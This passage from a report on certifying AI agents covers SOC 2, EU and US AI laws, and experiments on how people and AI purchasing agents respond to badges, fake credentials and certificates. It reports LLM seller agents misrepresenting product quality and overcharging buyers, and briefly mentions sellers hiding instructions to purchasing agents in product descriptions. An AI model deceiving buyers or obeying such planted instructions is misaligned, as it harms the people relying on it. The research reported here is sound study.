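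The AICPA represents the accountants who would sell the new service, and it also sets the rules for SOC 2 and oversees the peer reviews. Its members could lose customers under a strict rule, but a scandal could damage the whole profession, as the allegations of copied SOC 2 reports have begun to do.

The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. In October it opened a consultation on the criteria that accountants use to assess a company's controls (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments are open until mid-January 2027, so companies may face new SOC 2 criteria soon after the joint certificate launches.

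### Laws that reach agents

Governments have done more to regulate AI than to regulate the firms that assess it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to compulsory certification. Before a company can sell AI for certain high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and some decisions in education, the Act requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. The rule depends on how the AI is used, so an agent that ranks job applicants would need an assessment, while one that drafts letters usually wouldn't.

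For most of these uses, the seller does the assessment itself. The law requires an outside body mainly for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices, and for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. A European buyer of a hiring agent will therefore usually rely on the seller's own declaration. This isn't third-party certification, though it is more credible than an advertisement because the seller can be fined if the declaration is false.

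These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

New York City's Local Law 144 already bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. This would cover an agent that scores applicants. But enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one that broke the rules, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

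### Laws that reach only the largest models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and describe any use of outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire one. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on large developers of frontier models.

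Neither law does much for a company choosing an invoice agent. The agent's seller probably rents a model from another company and so falls outside both laws. Even if the model's developer reports everything California requires, the report will cover dangers such as help with biological weapons rather than payments to the wrong account.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar reach. Companies that sign it agree to let independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Buyers of agents benefit indirectly when the underlying model is safer, but they don't learn how the agent behaves with its own tools and permissions.

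### Who counts as an assessor

A law that requires outside assessment must also specify who can do it. A White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside assessors but doesn't define their qualifications. If companies can choose any assessor, they could shop for lenient ones, and assessors could favor their clients, problems that also weakened credit ratings.

SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm their AI caused. This protection would make certificates far more valuable, so more sellers would apply, but each would also be willing to pay more for a false pass. If a certificate saved a company $1 million in expected damages, the company could profit from paying a bribe much larger than the $80,000 in the earlier example. Victims would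 also lose some of their power to punish the company in court, so the state would have to supervise the certifiers closely enough to make up for it.

The British government decided it was too early to accredit firms that assess AI. In its September 2025 roadmap, it instead proposed bringing experts together to write a code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, as steps towards certifying individual professionals. It also set aside £11 million for new assessment methods. The plan is voluntary and covers assessors of all kinds of AI, including agents. Waiting to accredit firms is reasonable, because an accreditor can't judge whether an assessor follows good methods until experts agree on what those are. In the meantime, buyers have no official way to tell a competent assessor from a poor one.

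Accreditation bodies could accredit AIUC without a new law. They already approve certifiers of physical products, and could watch AIUC test a real agent, as ANAB watched Schellman audit a real company. They could also have another laboratory repeat a sample of the tests. An accreditor couldn't yet say whether AIUC's tests predict how an agent will behave in use. But it could check whether testers apply the same standard to every customer and count failed attempts, and whether the people who advise a company are separate from those who decide if it passes.

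## Do buyers choose better AI agents when they see certificates?

Even a well-supervised certificate doesn't help buyers who ignore it. House buyers in Los Angeles ignored the fairest school ratings they had, and many refrigerator buyers ignored exact energy figures. Erlei and colleagues tested in an online experiment how people respond to such information when they choose among AI systems.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

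The 330 participants made 30 decisions each: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each question themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Every correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% right on their own.

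Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants did not know how many. After each decision they learned whether the answer was correct, but then a new set of ten appeared, so nobody could find one good system and stick with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy figure of either about 90% or about 65%. All the good systems had the higher figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, to represent systems that do well on a test but badly on new cases. The figure therefore worked like a certificate that a third of bad systems wrongly receive.

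| Bad systems out of ten | Share of decisions delegated | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a random system with the higher figure is right | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 68% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 48% | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 33% | 23% | 34% | 8.0 (not significant) |

Seeing the accuracy figures did not significantly change how often people delegated, so the table gives one delegation rate for both groups. But people who saw the figures chose bad systems less often in all three markets. In the market with three bad systems, they got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten than the other group.

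The benefit shrinks as the number of bad systems grows because the higher figure becomes less reliable. When nine systems were bad, three of the four with the higher figure were bad, so people would have done better to answer every question themselves. A certificate that a third of bad agents can get can be useful when most agents in the market are good but is nearly useless when most are bad.

Another 30 people in the market with nine bad systems also saw a rating of each system's data, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They earned 91.4 more coins per ten decisions than people who saw only names, equivalent to about three more correct answers. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and each earned about 147 fewer coins, or nearly a fifth less, than if they had always delegated. They may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI,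 but the experiment did not test these explanations.

People who saw only names overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and practice hardly improved their estimates.

The experiment had no real sellers, so good ones could not enter the market and bad ones could not improve. Prices were fixed, so buyers kept the whole benefit of the accuracy figures, whereas sellers of certified agents would probably charge more. The systems answered yes-or-no questions and took no actions, and a mistake cost a few cents. A company choosing an agent to pay its invoices would have more reason to study the figures, and perhaps to keep the work for its own staff.

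### Trusting the checker

Buyers may also rely on a certificate because they know who issued it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course that used AI-generated study materials labeled as verified by an expert. The students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking the material themselves, and that they trusted the verifier, whom they knew from tutorials, rather than the AI. They might have trusted an unknown verifier less. If buyers of AI agents behave similarly, a certificate from a familiar accounting firm could persuade them more than one based on a better test by a company they have never heard of.

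A label can also keep reassuring people after the checks behind it have become careless or outdated, for instance because there is too much material to check or the AI model has been updated. The study recommends keeping a record of what the expert checked and when.

### When only some buyers can use a certificate

In the experiment, everyone who saw an accuracy figure could understand it. A real certificate may make sense only to specialists, which affects what sellers choose to build. In *AI as a Credence Good*, Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model two competing firms that can each offer a reliable or an unreliable AI service. The reliable service is slower and costs more to develop and run. Its seller can buy an honest certificate. All users notice price and speed, but only some can understand the certificate. The others would still benefit from reliability but won't pay extra for it.

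Suppose each user values reliability at $60 and would pay $5 to avoid the slower speed, and the reliable service costs $10 more per user to run. Users also differ in which firm they prefer, strongly enough that the two firms would each charge $30 and serve half the market if their services were equally good. To keep the sums simple, assume the certificate is free.

| Users who can act on the certificate | Price of the reliable service | Price of the unreliable service | Reliable firm's market share | Its extra profit per user in the market, before development costs |
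|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $40 | $30 | 50% | $0 |
| 50% | $45 | $25 | 58% | $5.42 |
| 75% | $50 | $20 | 67% | $11.67 |
| 100% | $55 | $15 | 75% | $18.75 |

As more users understand the certificate, the reliable firm can charge more and still gain customers. The unreliable firm has to cut its price, which also helps customers who have never read a certificate.

If developing the reliable service costs $10 per user in the market, neither firm will develop it unless at least about 69% of users can act on the certificate. Between 69% and 88%, one firm will. Above 88%, both will, because a firm left with the unreliable service would earn too little.

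Zhang and colleagues call one result of this a quality trap. When only 25% of users understand the certificate, a single reliable firm would serve half the market and create $22.50 of value per user in the market, more than twice the development cost. But customers would pay the firm no more than its extra running costs, so no firm develops the service.

In the model, a firm spends more on making its certificate easier to understand when many users already understand certificates, so investment is lowest where clearer certificates are most needed. Standard tests and common report formats, paid for by an industry or a government, could help start this investment.

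Liability doesn't depend on users' understanding. If each user of the unreliable service cost its seller an extra $10 in legal claims, the share of users who must be able to act on the certificate before one firm develops the reliable service would fall from 69% to 52%. A ban on unreliable services would also work in this example, but it would remove cheap, fast tools from people who use them for unimportant tasks.

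Zhang and colleagues don't estimate what share of users can act on a certificate, and that share probably depends on what the certificate looks like. Their model also leaves out people who rely on someone else to read it. Shops that insist on a UL mark already check certification for their customers, and a buyer's own AI agent could do the same.

### The Trust Layer

Mittal proposes adding a "Trust Layer" on top of protocols such as MCP and A2A, with checks before and after one agent hires another.

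Suppose an agent reviewing a contract wants another agent to summarise the clauses about who pays for losses. The reviewing agent would first read the other's listing for the success rate and test details described earlier and any known limits, such as lower accuracy on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (a few thousand words). It could then send a practice clause whose correct summary it already has, and look for a tester's signed report. After the job, it would add the result to the other agent's record for other buyers to use. The extra information is optional, so agents that ignore it could still work with the rest.

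The proposal also covers dishonest testers. A tester would deposit money that a harmed buyer could claim if repeating the test showed that the tester had inflated the result. Buyers would compare each tester's reports with their own experience and give less weight to those that were too generous. A buyer that trusted no tester could still run its own practice tasks.

Mittal proves that honest claims can persist if faking competence costs a seller more than the seller gains from it. Part of that cost is lost future business. If a seller values each period's earnings at 90% of the previous period's, a one-in-nine chance of being caught each period is roughly enough to make lying unprofitable. This assumes that a seller can't register again under a new name. Mittal also concedes that a seller and a tester could profit from colluding until buyers had enough experience to notice.

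Checking each step would also limit the errors that build up when agents delegate to one another. In the earlier chain of three agents, a check that caught and corrected half of each agent's errors would raise the chain's accuracy from 61% to 79%.

The evidence for the Trust Layer consists of proofs and a small simulation. The simulation uses no language model, and its sellers are assumed to succeed either 55% or 92% of the time. Nearly all of them stop investing in reliability without the Trust Layer, while 58% invest with it. Mittal says these figures do not indicate how large any effect would be in a real market. The proofs also assume that buyers draw the right conclusions from what they read, an assumption other researchers have begun to test.

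### How purchasing agents respond to badges

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated online shop where AI agents chose one of eight similar products, such as staplers or fitness watches. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, including an "Overall Pick" badge that resembles a store's endorsement.

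| Purchasing agent's model | Chance of choosing a product that it would otherwise choose 10% of the time, once it has the badge | Price rise that the badge would offset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.9% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.6% | 138% |

The researchers assigned the badge at random, so it carried no information about quality. It still swayed the agents when they received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page. Telling the agents to put price first weakened its influence. The agents gave the badge great weight without any evidence behind it, though they may be right to trust a careful store's endorsement. A "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered the chance of selection, to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

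The agents were less dependable when ratings differed only slightly. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. They did better when the differences were larger. A buyer relying on such an agent could pay a large premium for a badge and overlook a small but real difference in test scores.

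The agents' choices also depended on where a product appeared. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product near the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner, and telling the agents to ignore position did little to help. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. These models date from 2025 and later ones may choose better, but a seller can't assume that a certificate will have the same effect after the buyer's software changes.

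### Fake credentials and fast replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led project, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. When the customers' agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

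When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. They also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. In a market like this, a certified seller could lose a sale to an uncertified one that replies first.

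Some simulated businesses advertised false credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide or an official hygiene rating. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted these claims. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent more money to the businesses that made them. But the marketplace gave agents no way to look up a credential, so the stronger models may have discounted all such claims, including any that were true. With a real certificate, the purchasing agent needs to be able to check it with the certifier.

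### Markets where both sides are software

A purchasing agent also has to work out what the seller has to gain. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers of expert services. A buyer had either a small problem, which cost the seller 2 to fix, or a big one, which cost 6, and only the seller knew which.

When a buyer can verify which treatment it received, a seller that charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one has no reason to lie, because it earns 1 either way. A seller that charges 3 and 9 earns more by recommending the big treatment to everyone. The buyers in the experiment looked at how high the prices were, not at these differences in profit. Over 16 rounds, markets where buyers could verify the treatment did no better than unregulated ones, and letting buyers recognise sellers from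 earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. Both measures had helped more reliably in earlier experiments with people.

Liability did work in single-round markets, where every buyer took part when sellers had to solve the buyer's problem. Sellers also became far more honest when the researchers instructed them to care about fairness or buyers' welfare, but buyers can't choose the instructions sellers give their agents.

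Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* that sellers using GPT-4o misrepresented the quality of their products when customer ratings were the only restraint. The sellers did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a buyer could win by showing the claim was false.

Deposits like these could back a certificate that covers faults buyers notice. In the earlier lemons example, passing off a $20 agent as a $100 one earns an extra $80 per sale, so a deposit above $80 would deter the seller if buyers always found out. If they found out only one time in 20, the deposit would have to exceed $1,600. The simulated buyers always learned a product's quality after buying it, which makes deposits look more effective than they would be against rare or hidden faults.

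### Do machine buyers make detailed reports more useful?

Software can easily read a long audit report and apply the results to the buyer's own work. Suppose agent A charges 50 cents a task and makes a mistake on 0.1% of tasks, while agent B charges 10 cents and makes a mistake on 0.5%. If each mistake loses a $2,000 payment, A costs an average of $2.50 per task, including mistakes, and B costs $10.10. If each mistake is in a letter that takes $2 worth of time to correct, A costs about 50 cents and B 11 cents. Buyers should therefore choose A for the payments and B for the letters, but both agents would get the same certificate if the pass mark were 99%.

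None of these experiments gave purchasing agents full test reports, so nobody has shown that the agents would make this calculation unprompted. Their tendency to favor badges and first offers suggests a buyer shouldn't leave the whole decision to a language model. Ordinary code could check each certificate's signature, version, scope and expiry date, reject agents that fall short, and calculate the expected cost of the rest. The language model could then compare those agents on the remaining factors, such as how well each works with the buyer's other software. This would prevent a seller from winning by replying first or by hiding instructions to the purchasing agent in its product description.

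For this to work, certifiers would have to publish results in a common format and include the number of tests behind each figure. Otherwise the code might treat one mistake in 1,000 tests as proof of a lower error rate than two in 1,000, when the difference could easily be luck.

If more buyers read the full report, some sellers could also stop applying for certificates. In the earlier example of a $40 certificate, sellers just above the pass mark drop out once more than 40% of buyers read the report. Widespread use of purchasing agents could raise that share well above 40%. Buyers would then have better information about fewer agents, unless certification also became cheaper.
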